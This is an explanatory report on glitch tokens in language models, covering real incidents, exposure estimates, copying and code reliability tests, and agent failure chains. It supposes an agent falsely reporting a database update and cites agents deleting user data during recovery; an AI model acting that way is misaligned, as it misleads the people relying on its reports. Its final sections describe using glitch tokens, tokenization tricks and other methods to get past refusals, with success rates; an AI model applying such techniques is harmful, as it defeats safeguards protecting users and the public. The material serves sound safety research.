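ChatGPT's best-known bout of gibberish, which began on 20 February 2024 and affected many users, had yet another cause. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces it to an optimization that introduced a bug into the step where the model picks the number that stands for its next token. The inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips, gave wrong results on certain hardware configurations. OpenAI identified the problem within seven minutes of opening its investigation, and ChatGPT was running normally about seven and a half hours later.

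In February 2024, the arithmetic was wrong, so any word in a reply could be wrong whatever the user had typed. A glitch token, by contrast, misbehaves even when the hardware works correctly. The two are easy to confuse because the explanation of the incident mentions tokens and wrong numbers. Correcting the computation fixed the problem without any change to the vocabulary.

Endless repetition is another symptom that people associate with glitch tokens. For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an infinite loop of repeated tokens in "ChatGPT 6 (High)". They do not identify a token that triggered the loop, and the cause is unknown, so the report is not evidence that GPT-6 has glitch tokens, though it does not rule them out.

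Loops also happen for other reasons. In spring 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had written "are" about a thousand times while thinking. "Are" is one of the most common words in English, so its token cannot be under-trained. In the thread, *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue in long thinking sessions and that they had also seen it in DeepSeek and Codex models. In another thread, *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a developer described calls to Gemini 3 Flash that ended in "end.end.end." until they reached the token limit. The developer traced the loop to a setting that forces the reply into a fixed data format. The format sometimes required a token that did not fit what the model was writing, and the model got stuck.

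### A stray character in DeepSeek V3.1

The clearest damage to everyday work comes from an unexplained fault. In September 2025, a Cursor user reported in *Deepseek3.1 bugs* that DeepSeek V3.1 often inserted the Chinese character "极" into file paths when it edited an existing file, for example to add a function. The edits failed because a path with an extra character points to the wrong place or to nothing. The user answered on the report form that the bug made Cursor unusable.

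Other people had noticed the same thing. On the model's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user started a thread asking whether anyone else had seen the "极" or "extreme" problem. "Extreme" is one English meaning of the character.

DeepSeek released an updated model, V3.1-Terminus, that same month. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1 Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) mentions fewer "rare character errors" among the improvements. DeepSeek announced "no more random chars", but wrote more cautiously on the model's information page of reducing "occasional abnormal characters" that users had reported. It gave no cause in either place. The Cursor user considered the bug fixed in Terminus.

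The limited evidence suggests that "极" was not a glitch token. Models almost never write under-trained tokens, but V3.1 wrote "极" where it did not belong. The character is also common in Chinese, so the model had surely seen it many times. If "extreme" turned up in the same way, as the thread's title suggests, the fault affected two different tokens with a shared meaning. This is a guess, but a mistake in the later stages of training would explain that better than a badly learned embedding.

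Even so, one wrong token stopped someone's work in this case. A reader would have skipped over the stray "极" in a conversation.

*Anomalous Tokens on Gemini 3.0 Pro* is an even less conclusive report. A user who was writing a readme file for a bioinformatics program asked Gemini for manual installation instructions that did not require administrator rights. The reply was nonsense that kept repeating phrases such as "Mourinho well Johnnyfaat" and referred to tumours, which had not come up in the conversation. The title attributes the failure to anomalous tokens, but the request consisted of everyday words, and the strange strings in the reply may be a result of the breakdown rather than its cause. The long conversation before the request might have contained a trigger, but this can't be checked without the token numbers.

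Foreign words in a reply are not a reliable sign of a glitch token either. *rare llm behaviours*, an Alignment Forum member's 2026 list, includes glitch tokens but separately records that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes uses non-English words where they make sense.

### Who is likely to meet one by accident

None of these complaints has been traced to a confirmed glitch token. Accidental encounters may be rare, or people may not recognize them. But the strings give some idea of who is at risk.

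Programmers are the obvious group of users who might enter glitch tokens in ordinary work. "CHKERRQ" and "GETGLOBAL" are ordinary names in some codebases. The icon library Font Awesome distributes its packages under the name "@fortawesome", so a web developer who pastes an error message about a missing package may well include "fortawesome". Whether the tokenizer then produces the glitch token depends on its vocabulary and on the neighbouring characters.

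Speakers of languages with little text online may meet glitch tokens far more often than English speakers do. An Abkhaz student writing about their home town, for example, might use the word for "population" several times on a page. GPT-5's vocabulary contains several other odd Abkhaz tokens, along with some from Armenian, Gujarati and Thai. Complaints from these users are also less likely to reach the English-language forums where most of the known cases appear.

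People who paste data from elsewhere are also exposed to glitch tokens. "風吹けば名無し" was once the default name for anonymous posters on Japanese baseball forums. Someone who pastes an old thread into a chatbot for a summary might include the name dozens of times, and GPT-4o sometimes invented a meaning for it. GPT-4o mini read another such string, "€¦", as an ellipsis. Software that reads a text file in the wrong encoding can turn an ellipsis into "â€¦", so the model had evidently learned what the garbled characters stand for. This reading is helpful for most purposes, but not for someone trying to find and remove those exact characters from a spreadsheet.

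Users can encounter a glitch token without getting an error. GPT-4o failed a spelling test on the token "CHANTABILITY", which it spelled as "Chanceability". The token is the second part of "MERCHANTABILITY", which appears in capitals in the warranty disclaimers of many software licences. Programmers routinely paste these disclaimers along with the code below them. This causes no problems because the model has seen the token very often, almost always after "MER", and nobody needs it spelled out.

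### Estimating how often it happens

User reports cannot show how often glitch tokens cause failures, because nobody counts the prompts that went well. They also distort the picture of harm, because people post about replies that are funny or frightening, and one popular post can inspire hundreds of imitators, as "see the below" did. A plausible wrong answer attracts no attention, and a company that finds a wrong name in its database may assume it was a typing error.

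A rough calculation can give a sense of scale. If a fraction $r$ of all tokens in users' text are glitch tokens, and they are spread evenly, the chance that a prompt of $n$ tokens contains at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n \approx nr$$

where the approximation holds as long as $nr$ is small. Suppose that a glitch token turns up once in every 100 million tokens. This rate is an assumption, not a measurement. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then contains one with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, and an individual user could go for years without meeting any. If people send a billion such prompts a day, which is also an assumption, there are still about 10,000 encounters a day.

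One measured rate can stand in for the assumed one, at least for a single old token. The GPT-2 fragment " practition" occurs 13 times in the roughly 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, or about once in 700 million. Seven tokens this common would together reach the assumed rate of 1 in 100 million. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in the largest GPT-2, although many of these are probably much rarer. The assumed rate is therefore not unreasonably high for a vocabulary like GPT-2's. The other measured figure, from Li and colleagues, uses a much broader definition of a glitch token and leads to a completely different result.

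| Rate | Chance that a 1,000-token prompt contains one | Occurrences in a billion such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| " practition" alone: about 1 in 700 million | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1,400 |
| Broad definition of Li and colleagues: 2.1% | practically certain | 21 billion |

Most of the tokens counted in the last row are harmless ones like "CHANTABILITY". The first two rows are more relevant to users, but neither comes from a current product. OpenWebText consists of web pages, while people's prompts contain more code, log files and pasted data, where odd strings are more common. A count of strictly defined glitch tokens in the logs of a current chatbot would be much better evidence.

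Some users may type a string even if it never appears in OpenWebText, as is the case for " SolidGoldMagikarp". By a standard rule of thumb, an event that does not occur in $N$ independent trials has a rate below $3/N$ with 95% confidence. For 9 billion tokens, the limit is 1 in 3 billion, which still allows up to about 330 occurrences a day in a billion prompts.

Agents are likely to encounter more glitch tokens than people typing prompts because they read much more text. At the assumed rate, an agent that reads a million tokens of files and web pages has about a 1% chance of encountering one, and a company that runs a thousand such jobs a day would see about ten a day. Most would probably be harmless, for instance because the string is in a part of the file irrelevant to the task. How many lead to errors depends on what the agent has to do with the string.

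The calculation's least realistic assumption is that glitch tokens are spread evenly. Suppose instead that one prompt in a million is in Abkhaz, that one in every hundred tokens in those prompts is a glitch token, and that no other prompts contain any. The average rate is still 1 in 100 million, and a billion prompts still contain 10,000 glitch tokens, but they are all in a thousand prompts, with about ten in each.

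## Controlled tests of reliability

Models fail about half of practical tasks that contain glitch tokens. The best evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who took tokens that models had mishandled in basic tests and put them into questions, sentences and code.

### Questions, copying and code

They drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random from the vocabulary of each of five models and tested every token in three tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about something whose name contained the token, and another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether the answer was relevant to that thing. People checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 94% of them. In the second, the model had to repeat a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly. Differences in spacing were ignored, so missing spaces, which may have caused some of the failures in the vocabulary scan, did not count as failures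 here. In the third, the token was the name of a function or variable, and the model had to complete the function and use the name correctly.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The number after each arrow is for the same text with the glitch token replaced by other tokens that spell the same characters.

| Model | Questions about an entity | Copying a sentence | Completing code |
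|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.9 → 69.1 | 36.7 → 63.0 | 52.4 → 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.5 → 73.6 | 45.2 → 74.1 | 56.3 → 72.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.8 → 72.9 | 39.5 → 66.4 | 54.9 → 71.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.4 → 61.6 | 33.3 → 59.0 | 45.6 → 61.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 45.8 → 69.5 | 42.6 → 66.2 | 53.8 → 68.4 |
| Mean | 43.7 → 69.3 | 39.5 → 65.7 | 52.6 → 68.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the five, did best on every task but still miscopied more than half of the sentences.

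On average, 70.7% of the tokens failed at least one task. If failures had been spread randomly across tokens, about 91% would have failed at least one, so the failures must be concentrated on certain tokens. Tokens that failed any task failed an average of 2.3 of the three. Many of the 29.3% that passed every task may be among the roughly one in five glitch tokens that fail only the length test.

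Tang and colleagues report no results for ordinary words on the same three tasks. The 39.5% accuracy on copying therefore doesn't show by itself how many of the errors are due to the tokens, since an obscure string might be hard to copy however the tokenizer splits it.

### The same characters as different tokens

The replacement tokens provide the missing control. Tang and colleagues chose them beforehand, using separate prompts to find a split that each model handled well. Mean accuracy across the three tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8% with the replacements. The characters were identical in both conditions, so the difficulty of the strings can't explain the 22.6-point difference.

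The tokens probably cause a larger share of the errors than the measured gain suggests, because 10% to 22% of the sampled tokens, depending on the model, had no approved replacement and were left unchanged. If the whole gain came from the replaced tokens, accuracy on those rose by 25 to 29 points on average. Unusual splits also tend to lower accuracy slightly, which would hide part of the benefit of replacement.

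Better copying was to be expected, because Tang and colleagues accepted only replacements that passed repetition tests. But accuracy on questions about entities rose by almost as much (25.6 points, against 26.2 for copying). The models apparently knew things about these names that the glitch token had kept them from using, as with "fortawesome". The gain in code was smaller, at 15.7 points, perhaps because the surrounding code often gives the model enough information, or because the function can be completed without writing the name again.

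### The errors that remain

With the replacements, the models still failed 32.2% of the tasks. Even if they failed every task involving a token without a replacement, those failures would account for only 10 to 22 percentage points, so at least 10 points must come from tokens that had a replacement.

Some of these replacements are probably imperfect. A model may handle a split well in the selection tests but badly in a sentence, or it may know nothing about the name. Each glitch token was equally likely to be sampled, whether it was a product name or a fragment like "rastructure". Such a fragment probably doesn't name anything real, so a model can hardly give a relevant answer to a question about it.

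Models also miscopy ordinary text. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked several models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and Python code, along with random strings that look like login keys. Qwen3-8B reproduced 80% of the code passages and 67% of the keys exactly. One model wrote a lowercase "p" for a capital "P" in the middle of a key but copied the characters around it correctly. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that the larger models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also often failed to copy long strings with many repeated parts. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models keep track of their position by looking for a similar stretch of text, and lose it when several stretches look alike.

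Wen and colleagues' strings ran from more than a hundred characters to several thousand, though, which makes them much harder to copy than a single sentence. So ordinary copying errors probably explain only a small part of the 34% of sentences that the models still got wrong, but confirming this would require a test with common words in place of the glitch tokens.

### Whether the fault spreads to nearby text

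A single odd name would be a more serious problem if it also confused the model about the rest of a document. Tang and colleagues ran a relevant test, although they designed it to check that their replacements do no harm. For each of three models, they took 500 glitch tokens that at least one repair method had fixed. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a sentence of 40 to 60 tokens around each string, and a question that could be answered from the rest of the sentence.

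With the glitch tokens in place, the models answered between 87.4% and 91.6% of the questions correctly. Replacing the tokens changed each model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Of 1,500 answers, six went from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. If glitch tokens often garbled the facts next to them, replacing them would have corrected more than six answers. With this many questions, an average improvement of more than about half a point would probably have shown up.

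The test covered only passages of one short sentence with one glitch token, and the questions deliberately avoided the name. People reading about a product usually have questions about the product itself, and a model that can't recognize the name may fail to answer them even if it understood the rest of the sentence. The test also doesn't explain the roughly 11% of questions that the models got wrong either way.

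A second measurement did find an effect on the text that follows. Tang and colleagues placed 1,000 glitch tokens per model in passages of about 200 tokens and looked at how well ten models predicted the next 32 tokens, $w_1$ to $w_{32}$. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{32} \log p(w_k \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss means better prediction. Replacing the glitch token lowered the loss by 3.8% on average. To get a sense of the size, suppose the model gave each of the 32 tokens a probability of 25%. A loss 3.8% lower would correspond to about 26.4%.

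The two results are compatible. A passage that mentions a name usually goes on to discuss it, so a model that recognizes the name of an icon library will better predict words about icons. The improvement may come entirely from knowing what the name means, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the glitch token had disrupted how the model processed the words after it.

### Failures with well-trained tokens

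Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* that two tokens that each hold only part of a character can fail when paired, even if both are well trained.

One of their examples is "サーミ能". Computers store the third character, ミ, as three bytes, and the tokenizer splits the string into two tokens partway through them. The first token contains サー and the first two bytes of ミ, and the second contains the last byte and 能. Those first two bytes could begin any of 64 characters, so the model needs the second token to identify the character. Jang and colleagues suspected that it would misidentify the character if the two tokens had rarely or never appeared together in its training data.

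To rule out poor training as the cause of failures, the researchers ranked each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's embedding measures and used only tokens from the better-trained half. They then paired incomplete tokens from different writing systems, such as Hebrew and Korean, because such pairs are unlikely to occur in training text. They checked that the tokenizer produces each pair from the typed string, and matched every pair with two complete tokens of similar rank for comparison. The model got four prompts designed to make it repeat the string, and a pair counted as a failure only if the model got all four wrong.

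The test used 100 pairs for each model except Mistral-Nemo, which had 71. The last column gives the failure rate when the string was split at character boundaries, so that ミ, for instance, was separated from the characters next to it.

| Model | Partial-character pairs | Matched complete tokens | Same strings, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
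| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

In four of the five models, the new split reduced failures, even though the model had to reproduce more tokens, in a sequence that its tokenizer never generates. Command R is an unexplained exception. Most of its pairs combined Hebrew and Korean, but that doesn't seem to be the reason, because the new split cut failures from 32 to 20 when Jang and colleagues tried 38 Hebrew–Korean pairs on Llama 3.1.

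The embedding measures are an indirect sign of training, so some of the tokens may be less well trained than their rank suggests. But the complete tokens had similar ranks and rarely failed, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A scan that tests one token at a time can't find these failures. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 partial-character tokens, which form about 71,000 pairs that a user could enter. The 48% rate doesn't apply to all of these pairs, because Jang and colleagues picked especially improbable combinations. In normal text, a Hebrew letter almost never comes directly before a Korean one. But someone could deliberately choose a username that combines them, and Jang and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that a moderation agent might then be unable to write the name of the account it is supposed to block.

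### How a wrong name could pass through software

Suppose a shop uses an agent to manage its database, and one product's name is a glitch token. An employee asks the agent to raise the product's price. The agent reads the name and has to write it into a database command.

Tang and colleagues tested a close equivalent of this step. When the text contained a glitch token, the models failed 47% of the code tasks and 60% of the copying tasks. An agent can avoid the step if a program passes the name along so that the model doesn't have to write it out.

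The consequences then depend on what the model writes. If no product has the wrong name, the database normally changes nothing and reports no error, since a command that matches zero records is valid. The agent may still tell the employee that the price has been updated. If the wrong name belongs to another product, that product's price changes. In program code, by contrast, reading a variable that doesn't exist usually stops the program with an error message. These outcomes follow from how databases and programming languages work, but no study has measured how often glitch tokens lead to each one.

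Results from Li and colleagues give some idea of how often the wrong string looks plausible. When asked to repeat "NoArgsConstructor", a name from Java code, GPT-4 answered "NoSuchElementException", which is also a real Java name. A compiler would probably reject the swap because the two have different functions, but a text search for the wrong name would run without an error. Misspellings and unrelated completions, the errors most likely to pass for a valid name, made up only 2.7% of GPT-4's repetition failures, compared with 43% of Llama 2 7B's. Most of GPT-4's other failures were random characters, in response to tokens made of punctuation.

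Software often runs a command even when it is wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 commands that coding agents had issued in real work. The errors came from the software between the model and the program, which sometimes altered correct commands. Among the commands whose backslashes had changed, 80.7% carried out the wrong action without any reported error. A small change to a command can therefore easily go unnoticed, but the percentage can't be applied to glitch tokens because a wrong name may not fail in the same way as a wrong backslash.

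A visible error isn't always harmless either. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* points out that a model can write only part of a character, which breaks programs that expect valid text. If a program stops halfway, an agent usually rewrites the code and tries again, even though some of the changes have already taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined 145 such cases in recorded agent runs and found 30 in which the recovery did harm. In two thirds of these, the agent repeated an action that had already succeeded. In the rest, it deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The study covered failures in the agents' code generally and did not involve glitch tokens.

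Errors can also build up in a document that a model edits many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having each make an edit and then undo it, ten times over, and comparing the result with the original. Three of the strongest models at the time lost about 25% of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors that nobody would notice without checking. Python files were the exception, and 17 of the 19 models returned them intact. Mistakes may therefore survive longer in contracts or accounts than in code. How much a glitch token would add to this damage is unknown.

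There is evidence for each step, but only the miscopying has been measured with glitch tokens. No published test has traced a glitch token from a document, through an agent's command, to a wrong database record.

### What the tests imply for ordinary use

Sceptics can object that all these experiments use strings chosen because they fail or are likely to fail. A 60% failure rate in copying applies only when a glitch token appears, and most users may rarely enter one that matters.

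Tang and colleagues' own results on standard benchmarks support this objection. They tested ten models on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming without adding any glitch tokens. By their broad definition, 1.9% of about 31,600 model runs still contained a glitch token, and 489 runs contained one with an approved replacement. Using the replacements rarely changed whether an answer was correct. Five wrong answers became right, two right answers became wrong, and the other 482 results stayed the same, including all 101 in programming.

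Those benchmarks, however, seldom require a model to reproduce an unusual string. Most of the answers are a letter or a number, and a model can pick the right option without being able to write every word in the question. But in work with access keys, legal clauses or customer records, a single wrong character can make the result useless. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) calls under-trained tokens "silent failures in the vocabulary". Rare errors are more serious in such work when they are silent, because a wrong record may stay in a database for years, whereas a visible failure takes only a few minutes to deal with.

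The sceptics' best answer is that models already make many copying mistakes for other reasons. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned only 56% of the requested contract clauses exactly, though it also had to find the right clauses and put them into a set format. Anyone who needs exact text must check the output anyway, and comparing it with the source will also catch errors caused by glitch tokens.

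Repeating a task to check the answer works less well for glitch-token errors than for random ones. If a model miscopies a name at random in 5% of attempts, taking the majority answer of three attempts lowers the error rate to about 0.7%. If it misreads the same token every time, three attempts are no better than one. But because the error is consistent, a company can find the product names and database fields that fail by running each through the model once before it puts an agent to work.

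## Tests of whether glitch tokens weaken safeguards

Glitch tokens make at least some models more likely to answer harmful requests, but it is hard to tell by how much. One test found that 96% of harmful requests got an answer that a judge rated unsafe, while a later test by a team with some of the same members found 23%.

After a chatbot's model has learned to write from a huge body of text, developers train it further to refuse requests for things like malware or weapons. Many also run a moderation system, a separate program that checks users' messages and the model's replies. An input that gets a harmful answer despite these protections is called a jailbreak.

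Land and Bartolo warned that under-trained tokens might get around such safeguards, but they did not test it.

### The 96% result

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, a USENIX Security paper, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that glitch tokens "readily bypass safety mechanisms" with simple methods. The average unsafe-output rate across the models they evaluated was 96.36%, and it fell to 2.87% after they repaired the tokens by editing their embeddings.

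The paper's abstract gives these figures but leaves out which models the researchers tested, what the harmful requests were, who or what judged the answers, how many attempts each request got, and how the researchers chose the tokens. The 96.36% figure is also ambiguous, since it could be the share of requests that got an unsafe answer or the share of tokens that produced at least one.

The most important missing figure is how often the models answered the same requests without a glitch token. If they would have answered half of them anyway, the tokens would account for less than half of the 96%. The low rate after repair makes a baseline that high unlikely, but a repair that targets unsafe behaviour could also make a model more cautious than it originally was.

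The abstract also reports that the effect transfers to other model families, other tokenizers, commercial models and moderation systems, but it gives no rates for any of them. Transfer between tokenizers is surprising if under-trained embeddings cause the effect. A string that is one glitch token in the first model will often become several ordinary tokens in the second, each with a well-trained embedding. If the string still weakens the second model's refusals, something else must be responsible, such as the odd text itself or the wording around it.

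A less puzzling possibility is that the same strange string is a single token in several vocabularies, because developers build many tokenizers from similar web pages and code. Testing this would require checking how each target model splits the strings and comparing the unsafe-output rates for whole and split strings.

### The later test with random tokens

*GlitchPatch*, which shares its first two authors with the USENIX paper, also includes a smaller safety test. The researchers wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three open-weight models. Each request contained one glitch token, drawn at random from all the tokens that had failed a repetition, spelling or length test. GPT-5.6-Terra judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time on a random sample of 100.

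The researchers then repeated the test with four repair methods. Their own method replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters. GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding, GlitchCleaner attaches a small trained component to the model, and GlitchProber corrects the model's internal signals as it runs. The table shows the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer.

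| Model | No repair | Replacement tokens | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchProber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 21.4 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 4.9 | 7.6 | 14.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Mean | 23.4 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

Replacing the tokens cut the number of unsafe answers from 703 to 182 out of 3,000. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for each model is at most about three percentage points.

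Mistakes by the judge are also an unlikely explanation. Suppose that the judge flags a share $s$ of the truly unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. If the true unsafe-output rate is $u$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,u + f\,(1 - u)$$

When the true rate falls from $u_1$ to $u_2$, the measured rate falls by $(s - f)(u_1 - u_2)$. Because $s - f$ is at most 1, the judge's mistakes can make the drop look smaller than it is, but not larger. This assumes the judge has the same error rates on both sets of answers. It might flag confused answers more often, and glitch tokens probably produce more of those. The human check doesn't rule this out, because the 93% agreement isn't broken down by whether the input contained a working token or a glitch token.

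### Why the two rates differ so much

*GlitchPatch* describes its 23.4% as reproducing the earlier findings, but the result matches them in direction but not in size. Both tests placed glitch tokens in harmful requests, so the gap must come from other differences between them.

Differences between the models tested could explain part of the gap, but with an average of 96.36%, few models could have had low rates. Every model's rate must have been at least 82% if the average covered five models, or at least 64% if it covered ten. The most vulnerable model in the later test, Mistral-7B, had a rate of only 31%.

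The broad definition of a glitch token doesn't explain much either. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in the three models fail only the length test, and these may well have no effect on refusals. Even if none of them produced unsafe answers, the rate of unsafe answers for the remaining tokens would be only about 44% for Mistral-7B, 27% for Qwen3.8-27B and 20% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Repeated attempts seem a more promising explanation at first. If each glitch token has a chance $p$ of getting an unsafe answer, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries $k$ tokens on the same request succeeds at least once with probability

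$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

At $p = 23.4\%$, thirteen attempts give a more than 96% chance of at least one success. In practice more might be necessary, because a model may refuse some requests whichever token is used.

However, the same calculation should then work for the rate after repair. In the later test, the unsafe-output rate was 8.8% after repair with GlitchEdit, the USENIX paper's method. Over thirteen attempts, that would grow to about 70%, far above the USENIX paper's 2.87%. Repeated attempts could explain both figures only if the repair worked much better in the earlier test, or if the researchers counted only tokens it had successfully repaired.

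It seems more likely that the earlier test used selected tokens, specially written prompts, or both. Some glitch tokens may weaken refusals far more than others, and a random draw would rarely include the strongest ones. The "straightforward exploitation methods" mentioned in the abstract could also include wording that itself helps weaken refusals. An attacker can choose both the token and the wording, so such a test would fairly measure what a determined attacker can achieve, but not the effect of glitch tokens in general.

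Selection would also affect how to interpret the repair result. If researchers try thousands of tokens and keep those that happened to produce an unsafe answer, the rate of unsafe answers before repair is high because of that selection. Almost any change to the input could then lower the rate, because a model near the boundary between answering and refusing can switch from one to the other after a small change. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the tokens on one set of requests and measuring the rate on another.

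### Whether the tokens themselves are the cause

*GlitchPatch* avoids this problem by drawing at random, so its lower figure is the better evidence about cause. As in the reliability tests, replacement leaves the text unchanged, so the string itself can't explain why the share of unsafe answers fell by 17 percentage points.

The effect is probably somewhat larger for tokens that had a replacement. If 10% to 22% of the tokens had none, as in the reliability tests, and kept producing unsafe answers at the original rate, they would account for 2 to 5 percentage points of the remaining 6.1% unsafe-output rate. The rate for requests with replaced tokens would then be about 1% to 4%.

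This comparison still doesn't reveal how much adding a glitch token to a plain request changes the result. Let $U_0$ be the unsafe-output rate for the plain request, $U_s$ the rate with the string spelled in working tokens, and $U_g$ the rate with the glitch token. The total effect of adding the token is

$$U_g - U_0 = (U_s - U_0) + (U_g - U_s)$$

The test measures the second part, which is about 17 points. The first part is the effect of adding any irrelevant string to the request, and the appendix doesn't report the rates needed to calculate it. The string might distract a model from the harmful content, or it might lower the rate by making the request harder to answer. A comparison with a harmless rare word would help to show whether such effects are specific to these strings.

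A baseline from another study can't replace the missing one. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that a Mistral-7B model complied with 21% of harmful requests that had nothing added to them. The difference of about ten points between that rate and the 30.9% for Mistral-7B with glitch tokens isn't a reliable measure of the tokens' effect, because the requests were different and Lin and colleagues counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful. With replacement tokens, Mistral-7B's rate in the later glitch-token test was 9.2%, less than half of the 21% in Lin and colleagues' study.

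Changing how a string is split may also affect a model's answers. *Adversarial Tokenization*, by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, showed that splitting a harmful request in unusual ways can get it past a model's refusals even though the text stays the same. In *GlitchPatch*, only the inserted string was split unusually, and the version with that split produced fewer unsafe answers. If unusual splits tend to weaken refusals, the test would underestimate the harm from the glitch tokens.

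Results from the other repair methods suggest that unsafe answers don't come simply from tokens that a model can't repeat, spell or measure. Judged by tests of those three abilities, GlitchCleaner repairs about 73% of the glitch tokens in these models and GlitchEdit about 60%. Yet GlitchCleaner reduced unsafe answers by only a third, while GlitchEdit reduced them by 62%.

One reason may be that GlitchEdit, according to *GlitchPatch*, targets unsafe behaviour directly. It blends a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby ordinary tokens, which may give the model a more familiar input even if it still misspells the string. Whatever the reason, a model's ability to spell a token seems partly separate from its ability to refuse a request containing it, so a vocabulary scan based on spelling and repetition may be a poor guide to which tokens are dangerous.

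### What an unsafe answer is worth to an attacker

The safety test in *GlitchPatch* stopped each answer after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words of English. That is enough to show that a model has started to comply, but rarely enough for a complete set of instructions. A model that started to comply might still have given useless or wrong help in a longer answer. The cap could also have hidden some failures, if a model began with harmless remarks and gave the dangerous details later.

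Models also sometimes change course mid-answer. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used automatically generated inputs to force models to produce specific text. Some models produced the forced text and then returned to normal, for example by objecting to what they had just written. A judge who sees only the beginning of such an answer would miss the recovery.

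The most severely under-trained tokens may make a model's answer nonsensical. vauban is a tool that searches for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis* examined two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reports that 20 of 22 confirmed glitch tokens stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. But the models wrote random fragments in many languages instead of harmful instructions.

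The developers measured this confusion as entropy, the quantity Wu and colleagues used to search for glitch tokens. Entropy was about 1.9 for ordinary tokens and between 9.0 and 9.8 for the glitch tokens. If the developers used natural logarithms, as is usual, an entropy of 1.9 is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and the values for glitch tokens are equivalent to choosing among at least 8,000.

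According to vauban's developers, glitch tokens do not get around a model's safeguards in any meaningful sense. The model fails to refuse because it no longer understands the request, so it can't fulfil it either. For this reason, vauban can leave suspected glitch tokens out of its search, where picking one would waste a step.

The LessWrong post *An examination of GPT-2's boring yet effective glitch* reports that a few tokens made GPT-2 produce long, repetitive lists of names from games and mythology. A version of the largest GPT-2 that the author had retrained to resist jailbreaks still produced such text in tests of 200 attempts each. Nothing in the output would have helped someone who wanted dangerous information.

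These results may not hold for glitch tokens in general. The two Qwen models are tiny by current standards, and vauban's developers counted only tokens that caused extreme confusion in all of several prompts, about 0.3% to 0.6% of the vocabulary. The tokens in *GlitchPatch* came from the 12% to 20% of the vocabulary that failed at least one basic task, and most of them are much less disruptive. In the reliability tests, models answered about nine in ten questions correctly when the answer was in the text next to a glitch token, so they could presumably also understand most of a harmful request that contained one.

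An attacker therefore needs a token that disrupts the refusal without garbling the rest of the answer. Such tokens may exist, since the judge in *GlitchPatch* rated hundreds of answers unsafe and people mostly agreed with its ratings. But "unsafe" covers everything from a vague first step to working instructions, and the published results do not separate the two. An attacker who wants only an offensive reply, perhaps to embarrass a company, needs a much less detailed answer than one who wants to build a weapon.

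### Easier ways to get a harmful answer

Sceptics can accept that some glitch tokens weaken refusals but doubt that attackers would use them. In early 2026, *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) tested a range of other attack methods on commercial models. The weighted success rate was 42.8% against Claude, 55.9% against GPT-5 and 59.5% against Gemini. The defences worked best against changes to the literal text of a request, which is the kind of change a glitch token makes. They were weaker when an attacker disguised the request's purpose.

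These rates can't be compared directly with the 23.4% for glitch tokens, because the models, requests and measures all differ. Still, the study shows that an attacker who can write a persuasive message already has methods that work on leading products.

Spelling changes can also weaken refusals without glitch tokens. In *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) got harmful requests past safeguards by mixing languages and spelling sensitive words by sound, which changes the words' tokens but keeps the request understandable.

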